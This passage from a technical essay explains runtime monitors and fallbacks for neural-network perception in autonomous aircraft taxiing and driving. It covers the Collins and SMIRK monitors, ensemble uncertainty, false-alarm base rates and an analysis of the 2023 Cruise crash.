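The order reflects how quickly errors grow. If the GPS velocity is wrong by 0.1 m/s sideways, the position estimate will be off by 1 metre after ten seconds. An error of 0.02 m/s² in measured acceleration also puts the estimate off by 1 metre after ten seconds, but by 4 metres after twenty. The vision monitor takes a new position measurement from each image, so the system uses it to correct the GPS estimate. The inertial monitor starts from the best estimate available from either of the others.

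The monitor selector continually picks the estimate with the highest confidence, and the contingency manager uses that estimate to issue one of three commands. NORMAL lets the network steer, SLOW reduces the aircraft's speed, and HALT, the fallback, stops the aircraft. Either the aircraft's current position or its predicted stopping position can trigger SLOW or HALT.

Collins added SLOW because stopping on a runway has drawbacks, and one of the project's safety requirements was to minimise unnecessary stops. A slower aircraft needs less room to stop. Slowing down also allows time for the network's estimate to improve, for instance once the aircraft has passed a runway crossing, and for the monitor's uncertainty to fall.

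To test the system, the team deliberately used badly trained networks. One had seen only morning images and had to taxi at 4 p.m., and another had seen only afternoon images and had to taxi at noon. Cofer reports that the monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe in both cases. These tests demonstrate that the mechanism works, but they do not show how reliable it is, because Cofer does not give the number of runs or the rates of missed dangers and unnecessary stops.

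Asaadi and colleagues, who built a different monitor in the same DARPA programme, do give such figures. Their monitor is a statistical model that uses the camera image, the network's estimates and the aircraft's recent movement to calculate the probability that the aircraft is within 2 metres of the centreline. If the probability that it is outside that range reaches 30 percent, the monitor classes the taxiing as no longer assured, and the system may slow or stop the aircraft.

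The tests used simulated conditions that were not used to develop the network or the monitor. For a network trained on afternoon images, the monitor classified every case correctly in all three test conditions. The results for a network trained only on clear weather were mixed.

| Test condition | Real deviations beyond 2 m detected, by network alone | Detected by monitor | False alarms by monitor |
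|---|---|---|---|
| Overcast, 12:15 p.m. | 1% | 99% | 20% |
| Clear, 11:45 a.m. | 20% | 80% | 2% |

In the overcast test, the network almost never detected that the aircraft was beyond the limit, while the monitor almost always did. But the monitor raised a false alarm in a fifth of the cases where the aircraft was within the limit. In the clear test, the monitor missed a fifth of the deviations. Asaadi and colleagues say they are cautiously optimistic and acknowledge that their validation is not exhaustive.

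Boeing also tried the programme's tools on a small test aircraft. *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), a DARPA announcement reprinted in Space Daily, reports that the aircraft detected an obstacle while taxiing and went round it, and that it stopped when someone obscured the camera feed or added noise to it. The announcement covers tools from Collins and two other teams together, so the success cannot be credited to any one monitor.

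### When the switch has to act

An aircraft keeps moving after its monitor detects a problem. Suppose it is travelling at 10 m/s, the brakes take effect half a second after detection, and it then slows at 2 m/s². It covers 5 metres during the delay and $10^2/(2 \times 2) = 25$ metres while braking, or 30 metres in all.

An aircraft pointing 5 degrees away from the centreline also moves sideways as it travels. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) models this sideways movement as speed times time times the sine of the heading error. Over 30 metres of travel, this gives $30 \times \sin 5° \approx 2.6$ metres. An aircraft that begins its emergency stop 2 metres from the edge will therefore leave the runway, even if its brakes work perfectly.

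The general condition for leaving the network in control is

$$y + \left(v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b}\right)\sin\theta + e < w$$

where $y$ is the estimated distance from the centreline, $v$ the speed, $\tau$ the delay, $b$ the braking deceleration, $\theta$ the angle at which the aircraft is heading outwards, $e$ the largest error in the monitor's estimate and $w$ the distance from the centreline to the limit. The monitor has to trigger the stop before the left side reaches $w$.

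*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), an analysis of the same taxiing system, treats any position more than 8 metres from the centreline as an error. With that limit and a perfectly accurate monitor, the aircraft in the example must switch to the fallback by the time it is 5.4 metres from the centreline. In the table, only one value changes at a time.

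| Change to the example | Stopping distance | Sideways drift | Latest point for the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 m | 2.6 m | 5.4 m |
| Speed of 5 m/s | 8.75 m | 0.8 m | 7.2 m |
| Braking at 1 m/s² | 55 m | 4.8 m | 3.2 m |
| Delay of 1.5 s | 40 m | 3.5 m | 4.5 m |
| Heading 15 degrees off | 30 m | 7.8 m | 0.2 m |

The second row shows why the SLOW command is useful. Halving the speed reduces the drift by about 70 percent and gives the network almost 2 metres more room before the aircraft has to stop. The delay in the fourth row is plausible if images arrive slowly. In the simulations for *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020), the camera took one picture a second, so up to a second could pass before a monitor that relied on it received an image showing a problem.

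At more than about 15.5 degrees, braking alone cannot keep the aircraft within the limit even if it starts on the centreline. The calculation also assumes a constant heading, but a faulty network may be steering outwards. If the aircraft turns from 5 to 10 degrees during the half-second delay and then brakes in a straight line, it drifts about 5 metres instead of 2.6. The switch therefore has to allow for the worst steering command the network could give before the brakes take effect.

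Asaadi and colleagues dealt with the same problem by having their monitor predict about two seconds ahead. They based this period on the time the aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the 2-metre line.

### What engineers have to verify before release

Collins generated the monitor selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, along with a proof that the software matches the specifications. The proof rules out programming mistakes in both components, but it does not show that the braking figures are right for a wet runway or that the specified threshold leaves enough room. Engineers therefore still need to test the brakes, the delay and the monitors' accuracy.

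According to Sha, developers must also verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple components, and that these components run on time and keep working despite every fault the design allows for. A monitor that shares a computer with the network, for example, is no use if the network can take up all the processing time.

The demonstrator only partly meets Burton and McDermid's condition that a monitor use a fundamentally different model from the main system. The GPS monitor is valuable because low sun and shadows do not affect it. The vision monitor uses a different method from the network but still relies on a camera image, so a dirty lens or missing runway markings could affect both. A vision error could also spread to the GPS monitor, the preferred one, because the system corrects its GPS position from the vision estimate. If the vision monitor mistook a marking at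 a runway crossing for the centreline, two apparently independent estimates might agree on the wrong position. The team would have to look for such common failures during design.

Adding monitors does not always make a system more reliable. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a summary of Sha's 2001 paper, Foo notes that dividing effort among diverse components can raise or lower reliability depending on how engineers combine them, and that a simple, reliable core matters more. Asaadi and colleagues' monitor is itself partly learned, with 280 decision trees fitted to runway images. They left it to later work to establish whether its software can be relied on.

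The 30 percent threshold is also a compromise, which Asaadi and colleagues set partly by engineering judgement. A monitor that stops the aircraft at the first sign of doubt will rarely let it veer off the runway, but it will often leave the aircraft standing where others need to land.

Improving the network is still useful when the aircraft has a monitor. In Fremont and colleagues' simulations, the aircraft left the runway in 9.1 percent of runs with the original network. If the monitor and fallback failed once in every 1,000 times they were needed, independently of the network, the protected aircraft would leave the runway in about 9 of every 100,000 runs. With the retrained network, it would do so in about 0.5 of every 100,000 runs, and it would also stop far less often. The benefits of retraining and monitoring multiply only to the extent that the network fails independently of the monitor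 and fallback.

### Why a runway suits the pattern better than a street

Engineers can describe the safe region on a runway in a few numbers because it is a strip of known width and location, listed in the demonstrator's runway database. The aircraft can use GPS to check whether it is inside the strip, without interpreting images. Stopping is usually safe because air traffic control can keep other aircraft away. The aircraft still needs separate protection against obstacles, which the centreline monitors do not detect.

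On a city street, the safe region depends on where other people are and what they will do next. GPS can show that a car is in its lane but not that a pedestrian is about to step into it. To detect that, a monitor has to interpret camera, radar or lidar data, the same task that makes the main system hard to verify. Cofer raises this as a potential problem for the whole approach, asking whether engineers can build a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. They largely can for the runway, but nobody has an equally simple alternative for detecting pedestrians.

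The fallback is also harder to choose on a street. Stopped Waymo cars blocked streets during the San Francisco blackout, and a car that stops or pulls over after a collision can further injure someone it has hit. The fallback may need to find a safe place to stop, which again requires perception and planning. A developer can make this easier by keeping to low speeds, where a car needs little room to stop, but the car may still obstruct an ambulance.

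An aircraft in flight is an intermediate case, since it has more space around it than a car but cannot stop. Cofer describes a later project in which a neural network plans a route around another aircraft and a conventional backup planner produces its own route. The runtime assurance system predicts where both aircraft will go and selects a plan. The team tested it with different approach angles, a moving storm and a deliberately defective network.

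This system depends on predicting another aircraft's movements, so the boundary of its safe region is less certain than the edges of a runway. Engineers also analysed Boeing's collision-avoidance network mathematically before use. They found that it always turned the aircraft away from a dangerously close one flying in the same direction, but did not turn it away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. Engineers can use such results to identify which encounters the backup planner must handle.

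### Aviation guidance on learned components

F3269 covers how to contain a complex function but not how to develop a neural network well. Two other efforts address development. In February 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance for comment on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. At the time, a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE was drafting a development process, AS6983.

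Under the draft, as Cofer outlined it in May 2023, developers would first define the ODD and show that their training data represents it. They would then verify that the trained network handles inputs between its training examples, small disturbances and conditions near the boundary of the ODD. Finally, they would show that the version installed on the aircraft keeps these properties.

Cofer expected progress first in two groups of applications. In one, a failure would have only minor consequences, so developers might treat the network as a black box and test it against its requirements. In the other, the network is small and has only a few numerical inputs, so developers might be able to rule out unintended behaviour well enough for critical uses. A camera network that keeps an aircraft on the runway belongs to neither group. Cofer concluded that complex networks could not yet meet the objectives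 for critical functions.

That makes runtime assurance attractive for camera systems, and Cofer includes it among the tools for trustworthy machine learning. Sha describes a precedent for giving parts of one system different levels of assurance, in which a flight guidance system certified only to Level C sends steering commands to an autopilot certified to Level A, the highest. The developers of F3269 also hoped the FAA would let a company change the complex function without recertifying the whole aircraft. A company could then retrain a network after finding a problem in operation, as long as the monitor and fallback still covered the new version.

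Recent work by He and Schumann combines the two kinds of evidence. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* applies statistical analysis and a monitor to the runway problem to help meet EASA's objectives. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) also uses the taxiing task, to study protection against errors in a network's position estimates.

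Researchers have also begun to work on landing. The network in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) outputs an uncertainty estimate for each runway feature it detects. A monitor then applies a consistency check adapted from GPS receivers, which compare redundant satellite signals to find a faulty one. If the check fails, the natural fallback is to climb away and try again, since the aircraft cannot simply stop. The switch to this fallback has to happen while the aircraft still has enough height and speed to climb.

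## Experiments with monitors for learned perception

The taxiing aircraft could compare its camera network's estimate with GPS, but a car has no such reference for its pedestrian detector. Without the ground truth (the correct answer about what is ahead) during a drive, a monitor has to infer mistakes from indirect signs. The image may look unlike anything in the training data, several networks may disagree about it, or another sensor may detect an obstacle on a planned path that should be clear. Research groups in Sweden, China and Germany tested monitors of these kinds in 2022 and 2023. Perception networks have improved since then, but the main difficulties the tests revealed are not due to the networks' age.

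### SMIRK: a monitor that can veto braking

SMIRK is an open-source pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published it with a complete safety case for its learned component. They limited the operational design domain (ODD) to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

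The top requirement is that SMIRK brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The hazard analysis identified two dangers. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, in which case the driver can still brake, or it could brake hard for something else, which the team calls ghost braking and which the driver has no chance to counteract. To prevent missed pedestrians, the team uses a detector, a neural network that must recognise a pedestrian whenever the radar indicates a collision within four seconds. To prevent ghost braking, it uses a monitor that must reject anything unlike the training data.

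The monitor is a novelty detector built from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. SMIRK's version squeezes the image by about 97 percent, into 1,024 numbers. It learned to do this on the development images alone, so it should rebuild similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The monitor compares each original value $x_i$ with its reconstruction $\hat{x}_i$ and rejects the object if the average squared difference is too large:

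$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2 > 0.004$$

How well the monitor works depends a good deal on which pixels it receives. When Borg and colleagues used the whole image, the results were promising for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone on the road changed too little of the image to be detected. They switched to the area around the detected object, stretched to the proportions of an average pedestrian. At distances under 10 metres, the method could not reliably tell a cylinder from a person, so they turned it off at that range.

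The developers trained SMIRK on three adult figures and a cylinder. Engineers from another company in the project then tested it on 208,884 images of figures and shapes the developers had not used: a woman in business clothes, a child, a construction worker, cubes and pyramids.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
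| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% in the specification, 3% in the test | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone made too many false detections, so the safety case depends on the monitor. The monitor rejected every simulated shape. Most of the remaining false detections were distant children whom the detector had found but outlined badly, and braking for them would have been right.

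The results in the other rows got worse. Within 80 metres, the number of frames with a missed pedestrian rose from 210 to 2,972. About 92 percent of the additional misses involved the construction worker. The detector had recognised him in those frames, but the monitor rejected the detections, evidently because he looked too little like the three figures in the training data. This problem had barely shown up in an earlier test with different figures, where the monitor added only 20 misses.

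The raw counts somewhat understate the monitor's usefulness, because 97 percent of the test images showed pedestrians. Most objects on a real road are not pedestrians, so a veto on ghost braking would be useful far more often. The monitor rejected just under 2 percent of the detector's correct detections within 80 metres. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met all its requirements, but it met the one in the last row only under the looser limit. The written specification allows 1 percent of sequences to contain repeated misses, and SMIRK with its monitor had 2.3 percent.

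An alarm from the aircraft's monitor slowed or stopped the aircraft, but an alarm from SMIRK's monitor cancels the braking. If that alarm is false, a pedestrian is left unprotected unless the driver reacts. Uber's engineers suppressed emergency braking out of the same worry about needless braking. This choice is easier to defend in SMIRK, which only assists a driver who is supposed to be watching the road, than in a driverless car, where it would be hard to justify.

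Missed frames do not necessarily lead to a crash, because one accepted detection is enough to start the brakes. In 25 simulated runs towards a pedestrian, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity every time and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead. In 13 runs towards simple shapes, it never braked. Four of the pedestrian runs used the construction worker, and the car avoided him in all four. But SMIRK follows the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so if the monitor rejects a person in the first frame, later correct detections of that person cannot start the brakes. Four runs are too few to estimate how often that would happen.

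The simulated scenes hardly varied apart from moving clouds. On a real road, the monitor could react to unfamiliar bags, signs, shadows and clothing.

### SOTIF Entropy: five networks and a traffic cone

A street cleaner bending down with his back to the traffic can look a lot like a traffic cone, since both have stripes in similar colours. A car that mistakes him for a cone will pass close by, and he may step sideways as he sweeps. *SOTIF Entropy* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2022) used this case to test a monitor based on disagreement.

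The monitor is a deep ensemble, a set of networks with the same structure that start from different random values and process the training images in different orders. Peng and colleagues trained five. The networks should give similar answers for things that are common in the training data and more varied answers for things it barely covers. Cones plausibly fall in the second group, since the training set had about 70,000 images of ordinary traffic and only 270 of cones.

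For each camera frame, the software groups the boxes that overlap and carry the same most likely label. It averages the networks' probabilities within a group to get $p_c$ for each of 11 categories, such as person or traffic cone, and calculates an entropy, a measure of indecision:

$$E = -\sum_{c}\big[p_c \ln p_c + (1-p_c)\ln(1-p_c)\big]$$

The entropy is zero if every probability is 0 or 1, and it grows as the probabilities approach one half. Some networks may not have detected the object or may have given it another label, so the software adds 10 percent to the entropy for each network missing from the group.

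Suppose the average probability is 0.5 for a person and 0.5 for a cone, and zero for everything else. The entropy is then $2\ln 2 \approx 1.39$. If all five networks contributed, this counts as medium uncertainty, which runs from 1.2 to 1.6. If only three did, the entropy rises by 20 percent to 1.66, which counts as high.

Peng and colleagues filmed the street-cleaner scene on a real road. The monitor's warnings were correct in 97.7 percent of the 538 frames in one video. They also ran the monitor on PeSOTIF, a collection of more than 1,000 images of difficult conditions such as rain, snow, poor light and odd-looking objects, where it identified perception risks with 90.0 percent accuracy and had a false alarm rate of 10.8 percent. Even with five networks instead of one, the software processed about 30 live camera images a second on a graphics card in a test vehicle's computer.

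The planner uses the entropy to set how much room the car leaves around each object. It surrounds the object with a potential field, a penalty that grows as the car gets closer, and looks for the path with the lowest total penalty. At low uncertainty, the size of the field depends on the object's label. Its basic length and width are 15 by 1.5 metres for a person and 8 by 0.5 metres for a cone. At medium uncertainty, the planner treats the object as a person whatever its label. At high uncertainty, it enlarges the field to 23 by 2.5 metres.

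To test this response, the team fed perception results from the videos to a planner steering a simulated car at 15 m/s and compared that planner with one that used only the label.

| Label of the street cleaner | Uncertainty | Planner using the label only | Planner using entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, then cone | High | Began to swerve, then returned to the lane centre | Completed the swerve |
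| Cone, then person | High | Did not swerve and passed right beside him | Completed the swerve |
| Person throughout | High | Completed the swerve | Swerved earlier and wider |
| Person throughout | Low | Completed the swerve | Much the same |

The second row is the most impressive result, because the car gave the man room while it still classified him as most likely a cone. But the evidence is thin, because all four runs come from one scene that Peng and colleagues chose because they expected trouble there, and the car and its movements were simulated. They also monitored only perception, so an error in predicting where the man would walk next would not have appeared in the entropy.

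### The Connected Dependability Cage: two rules and a remote driver

A monitor can also work without checking whether a network has labelled something correctly. VanAssist, a German research project on parcel delivery, aimed to have a van drive itself to meeting points while the postman walked his round. Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2023) describe the monitor they built for the van in *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving*. It checks that the van does not hit a stationary obstacle and that it operates only while its camera images are valid.

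For the first rule, the software calculates the area the van needs for braking from its speed and steering angle. If lidar finds an object in that area, the van makes an emergency stop, whether the object is a child or a dustbin. For the second rule, the software measures how sharp each camera image is and triggers a stop if the sharpness falls below a threshold. This catches a camera covered by leaves, but a sharp image of a street cleaner who looks like a cone would pass.

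After an emergency stop, the van cannot restart itself. A remote driver looks at its camera and lidar data and decides what to do next. In one planned scenario, the van stops at a narrow point in the road, where the walls lie inside its safety area. The remote driver switches it to a limited mode with a lower speed and a smaller safety area. The lower speed shortens the braking distance, which partly justifies the smaller area, but Aniculaesei and colleagues also describe the limited mode's safety criteria as weaker and require the remote driver to supervise it. In another scenario, children run after a ball, and the remote driver waits until they have left the road. If leaves block the camera, the remote driver calls the postman to remove them.

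The team first tried the system on a small model car on an indoor track. They then tested parts of it on a full-size vehicle, which drove towards a stationary obstacle at about 5 to 20 km/h on a test track in Braunschweig. After adjustments, the vehicle always stopped at least a metre short of the obstacle. At first, stray lidar points could have caused needless stops. The engineers discarded points above or below a certain height and counted only clusters of points as objects, and the vehicle then completed several laps without an unnecessary stop. To test the camera rule, they hung a cloth in front of the lens.

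These tests show that the parts work together at low speed. They do not provide rates of missed obstacles or false stops, and the success is partly due to the team tuning the settings during the same tests. None of the track tests involved a moving obstacle. The original design also had a second monitor to judge whether the van was in a kind of situation that developers had tested before release, but the team did not build it.

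Of the three systems, this one comes closest to meeting Burton and McDermid's demand for a monitor with a different model from the main system, because it can measure whether a space is empty without having learned what pedestrians look like. But it cannot distinguish a dangerous obstruction from a harmless one, so the remote driver has to make that judgement. If a fleet of 1,000 vans each stopped once an hour and each stop took two minutes to resolve, 33 remote drivers would be busy all the time. A snowfall that covered many cameras at once could create a backlog like the one that stalled Waymo's cars in San Francisco.

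### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Engineers often evaluate novelty detectors by how well they separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2023), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, object that this is the wrong test. What matters for safety is whether the network's output is wrong, and a network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. SMIRK's results contain every combination:

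| | Detector right | Detector wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | A walking adult in full view | A pedestrian cut off by the edge of the image, whom the detector misses |
| **Unfamiliar input** | The construction worker, whom the monitor then rejects | A pyramid that the detector takes for a pedestrian |

A novelty detector helps only in the bottom right cell and does harm in the bottom left. The top right cell is the most worrying, because nothing about the input looks unusual. The development data deliberately included partly hidden pedestrians, yet in the final test the detector missed 165 of the 1,031 pedestrians who touched the edge of the image. With the monitor, the number missed rose to 226. The monitor could not have reduced it, because SMIRK uses the monitor only after the detector has reported a pedestrian.

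Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, describe a similar split in how learned systems fail. The systems may react unpredictably to new events or behave inconsistently on inputs that are much alike. Novelty detection is aimed at the first problem. Disagreement between networks is more promising for the second, since two networks can differ on an image that looks ordinary.

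Reporting how many unfamiliar objects a monitor detected does not show that the monitor makes anyone safer. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) uses a more relevant measure, which is whether uncertainty estimates predict driving failures. Detecting unfamiliar objects is still useful because it can show engineers that a car is encountering things they never tested, even if the car handles them well. Those images are worth collecting for field monitoring.

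### When the monitor has the same blind spot

Measuring disagreement between the networks also misses some errors. If all five confidently label the street cleaner a cone, the entropy is zero and the planner leaves him only as much room as it would leave a cone. If none of them detects him, there is no bounding box for which to calculate entropy.

Networks that share a structure and training data are likely to share mistakes of this kind. Suppose each of five networks is wrong about 1 percent of objects. If their mistakes were independent, all five would be wrong together about once in 10 billion objects. But if a tenth of each network's mistakes came from a gap in their shared training data, and all five made those mistakes together, they would all be wrong about one object in a thousand. Adding more networks trained in the same way would not help with those mistakes.

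Developers can make the networks less alike by training each one on a different subset of the recorded experience, as in the ensemble described in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026). This should make their mistakes less similar, but the networks still can't learn about an event that is missing from all the recordings. A lidar check like the one in the van differs more, because it uses another sensor and no training images of pedestrians. It would still share some weaknesses with the camera, for instance in heavy snow.

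A monitor's position also affects which errors it can catch. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor that sits after perception and checks the planned path against formal rules, including a large part of China's traffic law. It relies on accurate sensor data, so if perception misclassifies a street cleaner as a cone, the monitor will approve a path that is lawful for passing a cone.

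Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022), in *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, use hazard analysis before release to decide where to place monitors. They start from a dangerous action, such as braking too late in their simulated emergency braking example, and work back to its possible causes. Wrong sensor data, a delay on the car's internal network and a flaw in the control software each need a monitor at a different point. This makes it less likely that every monitor sits downstream of the same mistake, although the analysts still have to think of each cause.

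### Why most alarms are false

Even a monitor with good error rates can be nearly useless if the mistakes it is meant to detect are rare. Suppose a perception network makes a dangerous mistake in 1 of 100,000 frames. The monitor detects 95 percent of these mistakes and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of the frames without such a mistake.

In 10 million frames there are 100 mistakes, and the monitor detects 95 of them. It also raises about 100,000 false alarms in the remaining 9,999,900 frames. The share of alarms that are real is

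$$\frac{95}{95 + 99{,}999} \approx 0.00095$$

or about 1 in 1,000. At ten frames a second, the car would have a false alarm every ten seconds on average and a real one about every three hours. If it braked hard at each alarm, nobody could use it, and it would probably cause more crashes than it prevented.

Even if the monitor caught every mistake, only about 1 in 1,000 alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.001 percent. Improving the main network makes the car safer overall but lowers the share of alarms that are real, because real mistakes become rarer while the false alarms continue.

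Test collections tend to make a monitor's alarms look more reliable than they would be in ordinary driving. PeSOTIF consists of images chosen for being difficult, so it contains many mistakes for a monitor to find. On an ordinary commute, a much smaller share of the monitor's alarms would be real, even if its 10.8 percent false alarm rate stayed the same. To judge a monitor for use on the road, a company needs to run it over long stretches of uneventful driving and count the alarms.

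### Waiting for a second frame

The software could wait for several alarms in a row before responding, which fits Czarnecki and Kuwajima's point that mistakes in a single frame rarely matter. Suppose it waits for three, and 1 in 100,000 sequences of three frames contains a mistake in every frame. If the monitor's results are independent from frame to frame, it flags 86 percent of the sequences with three mistakes, and the chance of three false alarms in a row is one in a million. In 10 million sequences there would be 86 real alarms and about ten false ones, so roughly nine in ten alarms would be real.

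This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that false alarms are independent, which is doubtful. Whatever causes a false alarm, such as a strange shadow or an unfamiliar jacket, is usually still there a tenth of a second later, so filtering removes brief errors but not persistent ones. If each false alarm has a 90 percent chance of being followed by another, three in a row occur in 0.81 percent of sequences. That produces about 81,000 false alarms, and the share of alarms that are real falls back to about 1 in 1,000.

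Waiting for more frames also takes time. At ten frames a second, two more frames take 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 3 metres. That delay is acceptable if the pedestrian is 60 metres away, but may not be if the pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. Under SMIRK's rule, by contrast, a single rejection counts for the rest of the encounter.

### Responding in proportion

The other option is to accept the false alarms and make the response milder. With about 1,050 false alarms for each real one, a response does more good than harm only if the harm it prevents in a real case is more than about 1,050 times the harm it causes in a false one. An emergency stop on a motorway probably doesn't meet this condition, but easing off the accelerator or passing a metre further to the left may well do so.

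With SOTIF Entropy, a false alarm makes the car give a traffic cone as much room as a person, which does almost no harm on an empty road. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the car would become overcautious if its perception often produced high uncertainty. On a narrow street, leaving extra room on one side may also move the car towards oncoming traffic, so even a mild response requires checking what else is nearby.

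Other systems build the steps into the response itself. The emergency brake that Gautham and colleagues monitor first warns the driver, then brakes partially in two stages, and brakes fully only if the distance keeps shrinking. REDriver changes the planned path as little as possible. It calculates how close the plan comes to breaking a rule and looks for the change that gives the greatest improvement relative to its size, such as a slightly lower speed before a junction. With REDriver, the open-source driving system Apollo broke the law significantly less often in simulated scenarios designed to provoke violations of Chinese traffic law.

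A system can also adjust its behaviour continuously as uncertainty changes, without an alarm threshold. *Autonomous Driving With Perception Uncertainties* (2024) uses a deep ensemble to estimate the distance to the car ahead from camera images, and bases adaptive cruise control on that estimate. When the networks' estimates differ by several metres, a controller of this type can keep a longer gap.

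The 2026 framework with differently trained ensemble members applies the idea to driving decisions. Its networks predict a range of possible outcomes for each action. The software chooses actions by conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst part of that range, so a manoeuvre that usually saves time but occasionally ends very badly scores poorly. The software also adjusts the slack in its safety controller according to epistemic uncertainty, which it measures by how much the networks disagree, and aleatoric uncertainty, which it measures by the spread of outcomes each network predicts.

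Ensembles are also useful before release. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) uses one to assess how robust a car's perception is in adverse conditions. Developers could use such results to decide in which weather the car should slow down as soon as the ensemble's models begin to disagree more.

If a car is allowed to drive faster or closer to objects when its networks show low disagreement, it will also do so when they are confidently wrong together, which is when it most needs the margin. A fixed margin avoids this danger, and one way to keep that protection while adapting to estimated risk is to let the estimate only add caution. The car then keeps at least a fixed minimum distance from anything its lidar detects, even when its networks classify the object as a cone with high confidence.

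## The 2023 Cruise crash in San Francisco: a fallback that caused harm

A monitor protects people only if the response it triggers suits the situation. On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a woman in San Francisco and stopped. Its software then began a fallback meant to move the car out of traffic, and the car dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

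Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with parts of Exponent's blacked out. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merged their timelines and drew safety lessons, which neither firm had been asked to do.

### Two collisions and a second movement

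The empty taxi was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars set off towards a crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, where a woman began to cross against the signal.

| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Taxi's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | Woman steps into the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the taxi's lane, then stops in the Nissan's, blocked by oncoming traffic |
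| −2.9 | 17.6 | Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | Taxi's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 | Taxi's front bumper hits her, and a front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | Taxi stops |
| 1.83 | Rising to 7.7 | Taxi starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 | Falling | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers a stop |
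| 8.8 | 0 | Taxi comes to rest about 20 feet further on |

Exponent calculated that the taxi would have missed her if its software had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact. She landed in the lane 0.78 seconds before the impact, so in practice the software would have had to react to the Nissan's collision, about two seconds earlier. The software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision, but it only checked whether either would enter the taxi's path. Exponent nevertheless concludes that the impact may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the first collision, which is hard to reconcile with its braking calculation.

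Exponent judged that a human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. But an attentive human would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car where it was or made it pull over, depending on what the car had hit, where the impact was on the car and how severe it seemed. In this crash, the location of the impact affected the choice, but the software's intermittent classification of the woman did not, because the software treated anything other than a vehicle as a possible person.

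The software located the impact from the positions of objects it had tracked just beforehand. At that point the woman was so close that the lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but was programmed to stop in the outermost lane after a side impact.

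The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but Cruise's map had the edge of that lane labelled wrongly, so the software rejected the position and the taxi set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping. With a correct map, the taxi would probably have stayed still even though the software had misjudged the impact.

The woman's body resisted the car's movement, causing one rear wheel to turn differently from the others. A monitor unrelated to detecting people detected the mismatch, and the software cut the manoeuvre short by bringing the car to a gradual stop. Otherwise the taxi might have continued for up to 100 feet. One of its cameras had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software did not classify or track them.

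Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Koopman therefore describes the case as one of functional insufficiencies, the subject of ISO 21448. The sensors could not cover the area next to and under the car, and the rule for choosing a fallback depended on information from that area.

### Does a minimal risk condition lower risk?

Cruise's software moved the taxi in order to reach a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that, despite the name, the industry definition requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk. The definition also leaves out the risk of getting there. A taxi parked at the kerb may well be safer than one standing in a traffic lane, but the woman's additional injuries came from the taxi's movement towards the kerb.

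Let $p$ be the probability that someone is under the car or touching it, and $q$ the probability that waiting leads to a second crash of similar severity. Moving lowers the risk only if $p < q$. Suppose a two-minute wait on a street with a 25 mph limit leads to a serious second crash once in 10,000 cases. To justify moving the car, the software's estimate of $p$ would then have to be below 1 in 10,000. Cruise's software had just registered a collision with a possible person and was not reliably tracking that person's location.

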